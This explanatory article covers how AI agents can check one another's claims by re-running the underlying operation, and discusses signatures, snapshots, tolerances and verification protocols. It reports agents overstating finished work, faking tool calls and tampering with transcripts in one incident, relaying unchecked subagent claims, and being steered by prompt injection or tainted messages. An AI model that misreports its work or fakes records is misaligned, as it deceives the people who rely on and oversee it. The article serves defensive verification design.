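# Checking claims between AI agents by re-running the operation behind them

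## Why a receiving agent would re-run another agent's work

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that works on a task by taking actions and reading the results. It acts by calling tools, which are ordinary software that the model can use, for instance, to query a database or perform a computation. The documentation of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, lists both of these uses. A call under the protocol consists of the tool's name and the values to pass to it. In an example from the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, the tool is "search" and the value is "otters". The software runs the search and returns a result or an error, which the model reads before deciding what to do next.

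Agents also work in teams and send each other messages. Google published a protocol for this, Agent2Agent (A2A), in April 2025. An A2A message consists of parts that hold text, raw bytes, a web address or structured data. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that the protocol treats each agent as opaque, meaning that its partner can't see its tools, memory or internal plan. When an agent reports "the tests passed" or "the average is 84", the receiving agent sees the claim but not the tool call that is supposed to support it.

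One agent, the sender, makes a claim, and another, the receiver, must decide whether to rely on it. The receiver can believe the claim or ask the sender again, which is much the same. It can also use replay, which means running the same tests or calculation itself and comparing the two results.

### The four parts of a claim

Whether replay can help depends on which part of a claim is wrong. Most claims about work have four parts, though senders rarely state them all.

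| Part | "The average is 84" | "The tests passed" |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Take the mean of the score column | Run the test command |
| Inputs | The survey file as it stood when the sender read it | The code at one revision, with its tests and settings |
| Result | 84 | 40 passed, none failed |
| Sentence drawn from the result | Customers like the new support desk | The fix works and can ship |

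Replay runs the operation again on the inputs and compares the new result with the claimed one. It doesn't check whether the agent's wording describes the work accurately, and the wording is often wrong. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, collected real conversations in which a developer challenged an agent's claim and the agent then admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported. Of the 339 such claims they classified, 235 (69.3%) overstated what the work had achieved. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the code and reported "Done". Re-running the tests would have produced the same 225 passes, but the agent had pushed to the wrong repository, so the change never reached the pull request (the proposal to merge it) that the user had asked for.

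Other errors come from the inputs. After pushing a fix, an agent reported that a production service was "deployed and healthy". The health check result was real, but it was for the older version, which was still running. Yang and colleagues classified 28 claims (8.3%) as this type of error, in which an agent attributes information or work to the wrong source, object or version.

Only 32 of the 339 claims, about 9%, misreported a number or the outcome of a check, the errors that replay exposes most directly. In one, an agent created four to-do files and reported that the total had gone from 6 to 14, but counting the files in the directory gives 10. The 9% probably understates how often replay would be useful, because a claim entered the collection only if a user noticed a problem, and a wrong average in the middle of a long report is easy to miss.

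Yang and colleagues also drew a separate sample of 435 work reports, regardless of whether anyone had complained about them, and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 (37.24%). They counted a claim as unfaithful if it went further than the agent's own records supported or if those records contradicted it.

### What a signature settles

Agents can sign their messages. A digital signature is a value that the sender computes from the message with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the secret key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since.

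Ghosh (2026), in *PCM*, gives the example of an agent that asks another to refund $120 on an order. The requesting agent says that a person named Alice approved refunds up to $200, that the refund tests passed, and that it fetched the order from the shop's server. A signature establishes which agent sent these claims. But as Ghosh writes, "A lying agent that signs with its own key signs its own lie," so the receiver still doesn't know whether they are true.

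Ghosh also tested this with 926 messages built from real test runs, web requests, file writes and human approvals. Of these, 712 contained a lie. Plain A2A accepted all 712, and models of six deployed protocols, most of which use signatures in some form, accepted between 504 and 712. Ghosh chose the kinds of lie while designing a rival protocol, so the figures indicate what existing protocols leave unchecked. They don't measure how often agents lie.

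W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024) warns that a credential can be verifiable without its contents being true. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) adds that a valid signature does not show that the signer included every relevant fact, and omission is a common way to mislead. Signatures are still useful because they make it hard for a sender to deny later what it said. A signature from another party that observed the tool call can also substitute for replay when nobody can run the event again.

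### Where false claims come from

The most ordinary reason to re-run another agent's work is model error. Language models sometimes misread a tool's output or report a success that never occurred. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure about.

Another reason is that the sender may have been manipulated. An agent reads web pages, emails and tool results, and anyone who can plant text in these can try to steer it, an attack known as prompt injection. The sender may then pass on invented facts or an invented approval even though its operator is honest. Anthropic reports large gains in resistance to prompt injection for Opus 5, which lowers the risk but doesn't remove it.

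The people who control the sender's software, or the model itself, may also misreport deliberately. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) cites a recent incident in which OpenAI agents hacked into the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident. The agents expected a scorer to inspect their transcripts and tried ways of tampering with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

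A receiver usually cannot tell whether a sender has made an honest mistake or is hostile. It does not need to know this to compare results, because a wrong average is wrong whatever produced it. The cause matters more when the results agree. A sender that made an honest mistake will normally name the operation it meant to run, but a hostile one can choose an operation and a file that are sure to give the answer it wants.

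### Two studies of agents' reports

Smyth and colleagues tested how common this is by giving twelve models five reviewing jobs: turning a software team's backlog into a plan, vetting a collection of mathematical proofs, auditing a billing service, reviewing a cloud configuration, and deciding whether a payments release could ship. Each job involved at least 100 files, and all the material fitted within every proprietary model's context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). Each model was run 20 times on each job, except for one model that refused three of the five, which left 1,140 runs.

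The measure was lenient, counting a file as touched if a single line unique to that file appeared in the output of any tool call. Even so, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%). A language model acting as judge then compared what the agent had delivered with the list of files it had touched. In 409 of the 774 incomplete runs (52.8%), the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, and in 213 (27.5%) it did not mention the gap. Smyth and colleagues call both groups misleading, and together they make up 80.4% of the incomplete runs. The agent admitted that the review was partial in only 152 runs. The misleading share ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna.

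When agents falsely claimed a full review, they missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% when they touched every file.

Smyth and colleagues also ran a version in which six of the models were either required to delegate to subagents or forbidden to, with 600 runs in each condition. Delegation cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195. The share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, but the total number of misleading reports fell from 276 to 183. Someone who relies on a delegating agent is therefore misled less often, but gets less warning when the work is incomplete. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgment that Opus 5 can relay subagents' claims to users without verifying them, which is how a false claim passes along a chain of agents.

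These percentages don't measure how often agents misreport in general. Smyth and colleagues made the jobs demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they refined them mainly against Claude Opus. Models also change quickly. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its newer Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had completed a task. I think the method of detection does carry over, since the researchers caught the false reports because they had a full transcript of every run.

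A receiver under A2A has no such transcript, and reading one would not guarantee that it caught every unfaithful claim. FaithDetector, a checker that Yang and colleagues built on a recent OpenAI model, missed about 13% of the unfaithful claims even though it had the record of the preceding work. The receiver can often inspect the thing the claim is about instead.

Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, tried this on AITRAP, a live platform where 19 agents share a store of problems and solutions. A privileged account announces repairs to the platform's code, often with the word PASS. Its 179 announcements between 31 August and 12 October 2026 named 18 distinct fixes. Eight were about the system's behaviour, which nobody can confirm by reading source code. The other ten each claimed a change to a particular file, and Lei and Lei checked all ten by fixed rules.

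The claimed code was in the named file for six of the ten announced fixes. With only ten cases, the 95% confidence interval around that 60% runs from 26% to 88%. The researchers also ran the account that announced the fixes, and they inspected the code without running it, so even the six confirmed fixes may not work.

The fix existed in all four failed checks, though Lei and Lei's abstract allows that a fix might "not exist at all". In two failures, the code was in a different file from the one the announcement named. In the third, it was in a file with the right name, but in a directory the search did not cover. In the fourth, the code was inside the search area, and Lei and Lei could not reproduce their own verdict because they had not written down the rule that produced it. So a failed check may mean only that the claim gave the wrong location, or that the checker looked in the wrong place.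 If the checker keeps no record of the check, others must take its result on trust too.

The study also required the file's last modification to be no earlier than the announcement, and three claims failed this test. The test deserves little weight, because an agent that repairs a file and then announces the repair will fail it.

### Three meanings of "replay"

Writers on this subject use "replay" in largely unrelated senses. Here it means running the operation again on the stated inputs and comparing the new result with the claimed one.

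Many developers use the same word for re-running an operation and for returning its stored result without running anything. Smyth and colleagues use it in the second sense when they describe going through a saved transcript to see which files an agent touched. Playback is a better name for this. It is useful for debugging and for studying what an agent saw, but it cannot test whether a stored result is correct. If the sender logged 84 when the true average was 71, playback will return 84 every time.

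*Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a replay attack, in which a malicious agent resends an old message so that an honest agent does the work a second time. Checking signatures does not help, because the copied message is genuine and its signature is valid. To prevent the attack, each message carries a task identifier, a step number and a deadline. The honest agent records each identifier and step pair it accepts and refuses to act on the same pair twice. It can delete the entry once the deadline has passed, because any later copy will fail the deadline check.

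Re-running an operation to check it can do the same damage as an attack. If a receiving agent verifies a refund by re-running it, the customer gets two refunds.

Averaging a column is safer. If the receiver does so and also gets 84, it knows without relying on the sender that this calculation on this file gives 84. It still does not know whether this was the right file, whether someone had altered the scores before the sender read them, or whether an average of 84 means that customers like the support desk. If it had got 83 instead, the cause could be a false claim, a row that someone added overnight, or a different rounding rule.

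## Stating a claim so that it can be re-run, and re-running it

Along with the figure, the sender has to state which file and which rounding rule it used. Without this information, the receiver can't look for the cause when the two results differ.

Suppose an agent that reads a shop's payment records reports that the mean refund in March was $84. The shop paid five refunds that month: $40, $60, $75, $95 and $150. They add up to $420, and 420 divided by 5 is 84. The receiving agent controls refunds and will pause them if the mean exceeds $80, so an error of a few dollars would change what it does. The sender could write its claim as follows, with an invented and shortened digest:

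```
claim:        mean refund, March 2026
operation:    mean, version 2.1
parameters:   column = amount, record type = refund
scope:        North shop, 1 to 31 March 2026, New York time
snapshot:     payments_q1.csv, SHA-256 digest 7c1e...
environment:  Python 3.14, no network access
result:       84.00 US dollars, from 5 records
comparison:   equal to the cent
```

| Item | What can go wrong without it |
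|---|---|
| Operation and version | The receiver takes a median, or uses a later release that treats partial refunds differently |
| Exact parameters | The receiver averages another column, such as order totals |
| Scope | The receiver confirms a correct average for the wrong shop or month |
| Snapshot digest | The receiver reads a file that has changed and blames the sender for the difference |
| Software environment | A different library version or default setting changes the answer |
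| Result, with its unit | 84 dollars and 8,400 cents look like a mismatch |
| Comparison rule and tolerance | Either side can decide afterwards what counts as a match |

An agent could put all of this in an ordinary sentence. *VST* (Li, Liu and Liu, 2026) compared structured messages with free text in a group of agents that search for signals to predict share prices. When both forms carried the same information, a model forecast the agents' later guidance equally well from either. Structure helped because ordinary software could check each message against a fixed format before anything acted on it. Li and colleagues also call their messages replayable, but they mean playback from a log.

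### Fixing the data and the software

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file into a short digest, and changing one byte of the file gives a different digest. If the receiver computes the same digest from its own copy, it has the same file as the sender. But even an extra space changes the digest, so two programs can save the same record and get different digests. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by writing every record in one standard form before hashing it, with sorted fields, fixed separators and no infinite or undefined numbers. In Ghosh's protocol, both agents also fix the digest of the document that defines the message format, so neither can quietly switch to a different definition of a field.

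The items also have to belong together. A sender could attach a genuine digest and a genuine log to a figure from a different run. Hu and colleagues tested this by moving real pieces of one record into another. When a record consisted of a citation and a separate log, the checker detected about 18% of the moved claims. Adding a shared run number raised this to about 23%. Their own method, which computes a single digest over the claim, its source, the run and the data version, detected 99%. Across 1,280 attacks of various kinds, it missed five. Removing one check reduced detection of the attack it targeted to between 1.6% and 6.3%, so the remaining checks did not make up for its absence. These figures assume that the software recorded each run truthfully.

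Keeping software unchanged between runs takes more care than keeping a file unchanged, but it is possible. *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026) comes with a package that anyone can re-run with one command. The command checks 779 recorded files against their digests, confirms that each part of the study has exactly the files it should, regenerates 13 outputs and compares them byte for byte with the published ones. It uses no network or language model, and the instructions list the four Python versions it works on. If an output differs, the program prints the difference and keeps the new files so that someone can investigate.

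Even calculations that use random numbers can be repeated. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) describes a script that recomputes the results of earlier experiments using a fixed version of the code, the original thresholds and the original random seed (the number that determines which "random" values a program draws). All 104 quantities it compared agreed, including statistics based on 9,999 random draws.

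An undeclared input causes more trouble. Suppose the shop paid the $95 refund in euros, and the operation converts it at the current exchange rate. The mean will then change from day to day even though the file, the code and the parameters stay the same. If the sender stores the exchange rate with the file, the receiver can repeat the calculation. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) lists what a record must fix for a re-run to work, including software versions, tool definitions, random seeds and a copy of every outside input, such as the response from a web service. The paper assumes that every input has been declared, because no checker can find an undeclared input from the record alone.

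### Choosing a tolerance

The recomputation in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* could reproduce one quantity, the ratio of running times, only approximately, because the published timings had fewer digits than the originals. The new ratios rounded to the reported values. Both sides need to agree before they compare results on whether values that are equal only after rounding count as a match.

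Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, sets out four such rules. They are meant for checking a number that a language model displays against a stored value, but they work equally well for a value that the receiver has just recomputed. Two numbers can match exactly, after rounding to a fixed number of decimals, after a change of scale (such as 84 thousand and 84,000), or within a tolerance. For a reference value *v*, the tolerance rule accepts any number that differs from *v* by no more than

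max(δ, ρ × |*v*|)

where δ is a fixed amount and ρ is a proportion. Solatorio allows this rule only where the text includes a word such as "about".

A tolerance that looks reasonable can reverse the receiver's decision. If ρ is 5%, the margin around 84 is 4.20, and the rule accepts values from 79.80 to 88.20. A sender could report 79.90 to keep refunds going, since that figure passes the check and is under the $80 limit. Rounding to the nearest ten has the same effect, because it turns 84 into 80, which doesn't exceed the limit. The receiver can avoid this by applying the limit to the figure it computed and using the comparison only to judge the sender's claim.

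Solatorio also proves that loosening a rule never turns a match into a mismatch, so loosening it after seeing both results can only help the sender. For refunds, equality to the cent is strict enough and easy to meet, especially if both agents calculate in whole cents, which avoids the tiny errors computers make with decimal fractions.

### Running the check on honest and false claims

To check the honest message, the receiver computes the digest of its own copy of the payments file and compares it with the digest in the message. It selects the North shop's refunds for March, counts five, takes their mean and gets 84.00. The claim passes, and because 84 exceeds 80, the receiver pauses refunds.

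If a language model re-runs the operation, it is safer not to show it the claimed figure first. In *VADE* (2026), a system that builds data-analysis problems from professional sources, a second worker gets the question, the evidence and a description of each required output, but not its value, and has to derive every output itself. It also checks against the evidence any premises that both analyses may share, since two workers can agree because they made the same mistake.

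Now suppose the sender changes the result from 84 to 78. The re-run still gives 84, and the verdict is "contradicted".

Someone could instead alter the data, for instance by changing the $150 refund to $130. The mean would then be exactly 80, so refunds would continue. A receiver with an intact copy would see that the digests differ before doing any arithmetic. Its verdict at that point should be "undecided", because it has not yet run the operation on the data the sender used. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) similarly distinguishes the ways a re-run can fail: evidence may be missing, the record may not match its list of contents, the policy in force may have changed, or the recomputed risk assessment may differ materially from the stored one. The checker has obtained a conflicting result only in the last case.

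A wrong month is harder to catch. Suppose the February refunds were $50, $70 and $90, with a mean of $70. If the sender averages those but writes March in the scope field, the re-run uses the March refunds, gives $84 and contradicts the claim. If the sender writes February in the scope field and "March" only in the description, the re-run gives $70, as claimed. To catch this error, the receiver has to compare the scope field with the month it asked about.

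Better records of the calculation don't remove this problem. *VeriGraph* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a data-analysis agent ties the numbers it states to variables in its code, so that others can recompute them. A small model trained to work this way left supporting evidence for 87.6% of its individual claims, compared with 78.5% for the best conventional agent in the study. But the software confirms only that the variable exists. The agent can still describe the variable wrongly, and a person or another model has to read the description to notice the error.

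Leaving out the $150 refund lowers the mean to $67.50. If the row is still in the snapshot, the re-run gives 84 and exposes the omission. But if the sender deleted the row before computing the digest, the file, the digest and the result are all consistent. The receiver needs information from outside the message, such as the number of refunds or a digest that came directly from the payment system.

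An honest sender can leave out the same row by accident. If the shop paid the $150 refund at 9 p.m. on 31 March in New York, a program that uses UTC will date it 1 April and report a March mean of $67.50. If the message includes the time zone, the receiver can see where the difference came from.

### Who chooses the operation and the comparison rule

All of this assumes that the mean is the right statistic. The median of the five refunds, the middle value, is $75. A sender trying to keep refunds going can truthfully report that the typical refund was $75 and name the median as its operation, and any re-run will confirm it. A sender that can also set the tolerance has a second way to get a convenient figure accepted.

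The receiver knows which decision depends on the figure, so it should normally choose both the operation and the comparison rule before the sender answers. For example, it could ask for "the mean of all March refunds at the North shop, correct to the cent". Sometimes only the sender knows how the data is organised and has to propose the operation. The receiver should still set the comparison rule and ask whether the proposed operation answers its question. A third party can also set the rule. Solatorio suggests that data providers publish comparison rules with their data, such as exact equality for drug doses and rounding to one decimal for economic growth.

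An experiment by Park and Choi shows that letting an agent judge its own work is dangerous even when the agent isn't hostile. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the agent claimed an improvement after each of 54 cycles of changes, but measurements showed no gain or a loss in 56% of them. A gate that relied on the agent's own verdict accepted every cycle, and the work ended up 19% below the best state the agent had reached.

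### Evidence-Carrying Termination

*When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) presents Evidence-Carrying Termination (ECT), a working check with most of the parts described so far. ECT decides when an agent may stop and declare its task complete. The agent must show how each answer follows from the results of its tool calls, and an ordinary program, not a language model, then checks that evidence.

The check starts from a contract, which the agent can't write or change during the task. It lists the answers the task requires, the operations that may produce them, the entities and dates they must cover, how many pieces of evidence they need, whether an answer may be empty, and the numeric tolerance. For the refund task, the contract would require one answer, the mean of the North shop's March refunds, calculated from five records and correct to the cent.

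The evidence comes from a ledger of receipts, which a trusted piece of software called the adapter writes from the log of tool calls. Each receipt identifies a tool call and contains digests of what the agent sent to the tool and what came back. It also records where in the response the value appeared, which entity and dates it covers, and whether the call really succeeded, because a tool can report success and still return an error message inside its response.

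To stop, the agent submits a certificate. For each answer, the certificate gives the value, the supporting receipts and the operation that computes the value from them. In the refund task, it would contain 84.00, references to the five refund records and the operation "mean". The certificate also contains digests of the task description and the ledger, which tie it to that task and ledger.

The agent can't submit code of its own. It must pick from a fixed list of operations, which Liu calls transforms. They include copying or collecting values, adding up or otherwise combining numbers, taking differences and ratios, sorting, finding the largest or smallest items, and reporting that no data exists. The verifier then works through these steps:

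1. It compares the certificate's digest of the task description with the trusted one.
2. It confirms that the certificate refers to the right task and the right ledger.
3. It rejects duplicate or conflicting records, missing answers and extra answers that the contract forbids.
4. For each answer, it confirms that the receipts exist and that the tool calls behind them succeeded.
5. It checks the number of receipts and whether they cover the right entities and dates.
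6. It confirms that the contract allows this operation with exactly these parameters.
7. It runs the operation again and compares the result with the agent's value.

If any step fails, the agent has to continue, and the verifier gives it a code that identifies the reason. An internal error in the verifier has the same effect, so a crash can't count as approval. In the refund task, a missing record or the wrong month would fail at step 5, the median at step 6, and an altered result at step 7.

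### How well it worked

Liu's first experiment used 36 invented tasks not used in development, such as looking up a value, adding up figures or comparing two dates. Each task appeared once with complete evidence and eight times with a planted fault, such as a missing answer, a wrong date or a reference to a receipt that didn't exist. ECT let none of the 288 faulty cases finish, while the main comparison, the core of an existing program that decides when an agent should stop, let 252 finish. Both approved all 36 sound cases.

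The gap is so large partly because of how Liu set up the test. The faults match the requirements that ECT checks, which gives ECT an advantage, as Liu acknowledges. The existing program also decided every case by simple built-in shortcuts, without consulting a model, and let through seven of the eight faults in every task. A language model that read the full record let through only 56 of the 288 faulty cases, but it also did not approve 18 of the 36 sound ones. That model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025, and a current model might do better.

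Liu then removed the checks one at a time and looked at the 36 cases with the fault that each check was meant to catch. Without the check for missing answers, ECT approved all 36 incomplete cases. Without re-running the calculation, it approved all 36 cases with an altered value. Without the scope check, it approved 12 of 36. Removing the check for failed calls or the check for non-existent receipts made no difference, because other checks caught the same cases.

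No planted fault tested the rule that limits the agent to permitted operations. That rule is what would stop a sender from replacing the mean with the median, so the experiment doesn't show how well ECT handles that substitution.

In a second experiment, the agent could keep working after a refusal. For the main analysis, Liu ran each of 22 new tasks three times from a point where the evidence was still incomplete. ECT never let the agent stop too early in these 66 runs, while the full version of the existing program let it stop too early in 40. Liu also ran the tasks from a point where the evidence was already complete, to see whether a stricter check would keep agents from finishing. Across both starting points, agents reached a properly supported answer in 97 of 132 runs with ECT and in 92 with the existing program.

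ECT used on average 0.9 more decision turns, 4,653 more tokens (the pieces of text that models process) and 2.3 more seconds per run than the existing program. This added about a quarter of a cent to the cost of each run, much less than most wrong refund decisions cost.

### What ECT guarantees, and its use between agents

Liu states the guarantee as relative soundness. If the contract requires the right things and the adapter recorded the tool calls faithfully, then whenever ECT approves a certificate, every required answer is present, its receipts are valid and in scope, and running the permitted operation on them gives the stated value within the tolerance. This follows directly from the steps of the algorithm. However, a dishonest adapter can invent a consistent ledger, and ECT will approve it. The digests reveal later changes to the ledger, but they don't show that the original entries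 were true.

ECT also repeats only part of the work. It recalculates the mean from the recorded refunds but doesn't query the payment database again. In the terms used here, it replays the calculation and plays back the retrieval. The difference in time can be large. Hu and colleagues measured 1.3 milliseconds for rechecking a stored record and 16.9 seconds for running the agent's work again.

Liu designed ECT for a single agent's decision to stop and did not test it on messages between agents. Much of it transfers easily: the receiver writes the contract, the sender submits the certificate, and the receiver runs the verifier. The adapter is harder to transfer because it is now on the sender's side, where the sender's operator could change it. The guarantee then depends on the honesty of the party that the receiver is trying to check. To avoid this, the receiver can read the refund records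 itself and build its own ledger. If it can't access them, it needs receipts that the payment system has signed.

### CoordX: every party computes the result

CoordX, a protocol for organisations that don't trust one another, removes the need for a single trusted ledger. The organisations write signed entries into a shared record, and nobody can change an entry afterwards. *CoordX Types* (Hyland-Wood, Ewin and Robinson, 2026) describes how the parties agree on what those entries mean. They use a "type", a short document defining what an entry may contain and how to calculate results from it. Each record refers to its type by digest, so nobody can change the rules after others have joined. Each party computes the result from the entries it holds instead of accepting another party's result. The same entries always give the same result because the calculation has no access to a clock, a network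 or anything else outside the record.

In the refund example, the payment system would add one signed entry for each refund. The type language has only whole numbers, so the amounts would be in cents. The agents would test whether the total exceeds 8,000 times the number of refunds, which avoids division, so they don't need a tolerance. The total is 42,000 and the limit for five refunds is 40,000, so both agents conclude that refunds should pause.

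A missing entry can still mislead an agent. An agent that has received every refund except the one for $150 gets a total of 27,000 cents against a limit of 32,000, and lets refunds continue. The sender can prevent this by citing all five entries in its claim. An agent that lacks one of them then gets the verdict "waiting" instead of a wrong answer. A dishonest sender could cite only four, and the rule that judges the claim can't detect the omission because it can read only the entries the claim cites. A calculation at the top of the record covers every entry the agent holds, so it would include the fifth refund if that refund has arrived.

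Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, tested what a shared record adds when one party cheats. They divided ten agents among three organisations in a simulated town, where the agents could try to rob or attack one another. In one set of runs, a single organisation ran the platform, blocked crimes and judged complaints against its own log. When the researchers programmed it to cheat, it let its own agents commit 71 crimes, deleted them from the log and upheld none of the 42 complaints agents filed. It also upheld all 55 false reports it made against innocent agents. When every organisation checked a shared record instead, the same cheating led to no crimes and no upheld false reports. The cheating organisation had no say over whether its own agents' actions were valid.

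When the host was honest, the central platform prevented crime just as well. A shared record is therefore useful mainly where the parties have nobody they all trust. In an earlier part of the study, signing every action without checking the entries left crime at about the same level as having no signatures. The researchers expected the main result because of how they had built the system, and the agents could not attack the protocol. The researchers also designed CoordX, or parts of it, so they have an interest in its success.

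### Running a sender's code safely

A sender may include its own script instead of naming a standard operation. Running it is risky even if it gives the right answer. *Policy-Backed Selective Regeneration under Tainted Inter-Agent Communication* (2026) considers an attacker who alters a message between agents, keeping the useful information but adding instructions that lead to unauthorised actions. It counts an attack as successful when the resulting program works correctly but also does something it had no permission to do. For example, comparing results would not detect a refund script that prints the correct amount, 84.00, but also sends the customer file to someone else.

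The receiver should therefore run such a script only in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files the script can read, what it can change and whether it can reach the network. The receiver should not assume that its own agent software provides one. *Harness Engineering* (2026) examined eleven coding agents and found large differences in isolation as of July 2026. Claude Code offered isolation through the operating system, but the user had to turn it on. OpenCode had no such isolation and relied on permission rules.

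Speed is no longer a good reason to skip this step. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux sandbox that limits access to files, the network and the operating system without needing administrator rights. The sandbox added about 5 milliseconds to a program's start on their machine. In Liu's second experiment, each tool call ran in a new process with no passwords or access keys, no network access and no permission to save files. Liu checked that these restrictions worked before starting. But the tools were simple and written by Liu, so the experiment doesn't show that the same setup could contain hostile code.

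Isolation also makes the result easier to interpret. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that files, caches and running processes from an earlier attempt can affect the next one, so the receiver should start with a clean environment each time. With network access, a refund script could fetch new data or get the answer from the sender. The receiver should also compare the results outside the sandbox, with its own code, because a script can exit with a success signal after skipping the work.

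Even in a perfect sandbox, the script might only print 84.00, and it would pass every time. To catch a fixed answer like this, the receiver can change the $150 refund to $155 in a test copy and see whether the answer rises to 85. But a more elaborate script could detect the test, so the receiver still has to read the code or write its own.

Accepting only a fixed set of operations, as ECT does, is usually simpler. The receiver uses its own implementation of the mean, and the sender supplies only the name and the parameters. CoordX allows more variety, since anyone can write a type. Its language has no unlimited loops, so every calculation eventually ends, but Hyland-Wood and colleagues warn that this can still take a very long time. A receiver should therefore check how long a type is likely to take to run before accepting it.

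ECT can re-run a mean of five refunds, but its fixed list of transforms doesn't cover every analysis. If a calculation isn't covered, the receiver must either run the sender's script in a sandbox or leave the claim undecided.

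## Operations on changing data and operations that act on the world

Two honest agents can run the same permitted operation correctly and get different answers because the data changed between the runs. Suppose the North shop paid a sixth refund, of $30, on 31 March, but the payment system recorded it only on 2 April. The sender calculated the March mean on 1 April from five refunds and got $84. The receiver queries the live database on 3 April, finds six refunds totalling $450 and gets $75. If the receiver compares only the two means, it will conclude that the sender was wrong.

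Re-running the operation on the sender's snapshot gives 84 again, so the verdict on the claim is "confirmed". The current mean is below the $80 limit, so refunds can continue even though the sender reported the figure correctly. The receiver needs the snapshot to check the sender's claim and the live data to decide whether to pause refunds.

The scope in the sender's message, 1 to 31 March, doesn't prevent the confusion because it restricts the date of the refund, not the date the system recorded it. The message also needs to include the time the sender ran its query.

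### Keeping the old data available

The simplest remedy is to save a copy of the file, but Rauber and Parsons (2025), in *Precise, Actionable Reference to Dynamic Data*, advise research databases against relying on this, because separate copies waste storage and nobody can refer precisely to new data until the next copy exists. They recommend that the database keep earlier versions of its records, along with the time each change became visible. The operator then stores each important query with the time it ran, and anyone with access can run it again on the data as it stood then. For the refund query, the data contains five records as of 1 April and six as of 3 April.

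Under these recommendations, a database must let users re-run a query on the old state and should let them run it on the current one. It may also list the differences between the two. That list would be especially useful to the receiver, because its only row, the $30 refund, would explain the whole gap.

Old versions take up storage, so operators often limit how long they keep them. Google Cloud's *Data retention with time travel and fail-safe* gives a default limit of seven days for the BigQuery database, which customers can shorten to two. Under the default, a receiver that waits until 10 April to check a claim made on 1 April is too late. Google Cloud's *Introduction to table snapshots* explains that a user can keep a version indefinitely by saving a snapshot of the table as it was at any point in the past seven days. For each snapshot, BigQuery stores only the bytes that differ from the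 original table, so a snapshot of a table that rarely changes costs little.

An operator could instead keep a log of changes and work backwards from the current data. Rauber and Parsons discourage this because rebuilding an old state is slow and can interrupt normal use of the database.

Sometimes the operator has to delete old data, for instance to comply with the law. Rauber and Parsons recommend storing a digest of each query's result, so that a later re-run on incomplete data can be detected. If the digests differ because data was deleted, the receiver's verdict should be "undecided". Keeping everything forever also has drawbacks, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends a retention policy that keeps what recovery requires and sets a date for removing the rest.

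A snapshot of an agent's whole working environment is harder to get right than a copy of one file. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) describes a test that restores five copies of each snapshot and compares their digests. All 144 checks passed, and the test detected all 45 changes that the researchers made deliberately. But the test cannot detect what a snapshot left out. If a snapshot includes the payments file but not the exchange rates, all five copies will match even though they lack the rates. To find such a gap, someone has to restore the snapshot elsewhere and try to continue the work from it.

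### Clocks, random numbers and the order of rows

Some operations give a different answer even if the data stays the same. "Refunds in the last 30 days" covers a different period each day. The sender can avoid this by writing out the start and end dates. If the program reads the clock in many places, recording software can store each reading and return it during the re-run. agentrr, a debugging tool for agents, does this for clock readings and random draws. Every reading has to pass through the recorder, because any that bypasses it becomes an undeclared input.

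Fixing the random seed works well for ordinary software that the receiver runs itself, but less well for a service that someone else runs. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, advises recording the seed but warns that doing so doesn't guarantee that a remote service will repeat its output.

The order of rows is easier to overlook. SQL, the standard database query language, has a LIMIT clause that returns only a given number of rows. The PostgreSQL manual warns that unless the query puts the rows in a unique order, the user gets an "unpredictable subset" of them. If two of the shop's refunds were $75 each and the sender asked for the three largest, the database would return $150, $95 and either of the $75 refunds, so two honest agents could name different customers. Sorting by amount and then by refund number removes the ambiguity and adds only a little work for the database.

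Even an average can differ slightly between database systems, because they may round or add numbers differently. Rauber and Parsons therefore suggest using the stored query only to select the data and doing such calculations afterwards. In the refund example, the query would return the five records and each agent would calculate the average itself.

### What counts as the same result

Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026), in *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, measured how often a re-run reproduces honest results when almost nothing has changed. Their agent looked for defects in the Slovak part of FineWeb2, a collection of web text for training language models. It used read-only tools on a fixed set of 26.5 million documents, and the software logged every call. The researchers later re-ran, on the same data, all 147 deterministic calls from three investigations.

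Of the 147 calls, 139 returned exactly the same bytes, five returned the same rows in a different order, and three returned different rows. Those three differed because rows tied at a LIMIT cutoff. Two of them listed websites with equal numbers of documents, and the third was a query in which six web addresses tied. Šuppa and colleagues have since given the website tool a unique sort order, but they can't do the same for queries that the agent writes itself.

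A receiver that insisted on identical bytes would have rejected eight honest results out of 147, or about 5%. If it had ignored the order of the rows, it would have rejected three. The right level of comparison depends on what the sender claimed:

| Level | Differences it ignores | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes | None | Files and compiled programs |
| Rows as a set | Order | Lists of records |
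| Value within a tolerance | Small numerical differences | Totals and averages |
| Sequence of tool calls | Wording of the final answer | Claims about how an agent did the work |
| Final decision | Everything the agent did on the way | Claims about the outcome alone |

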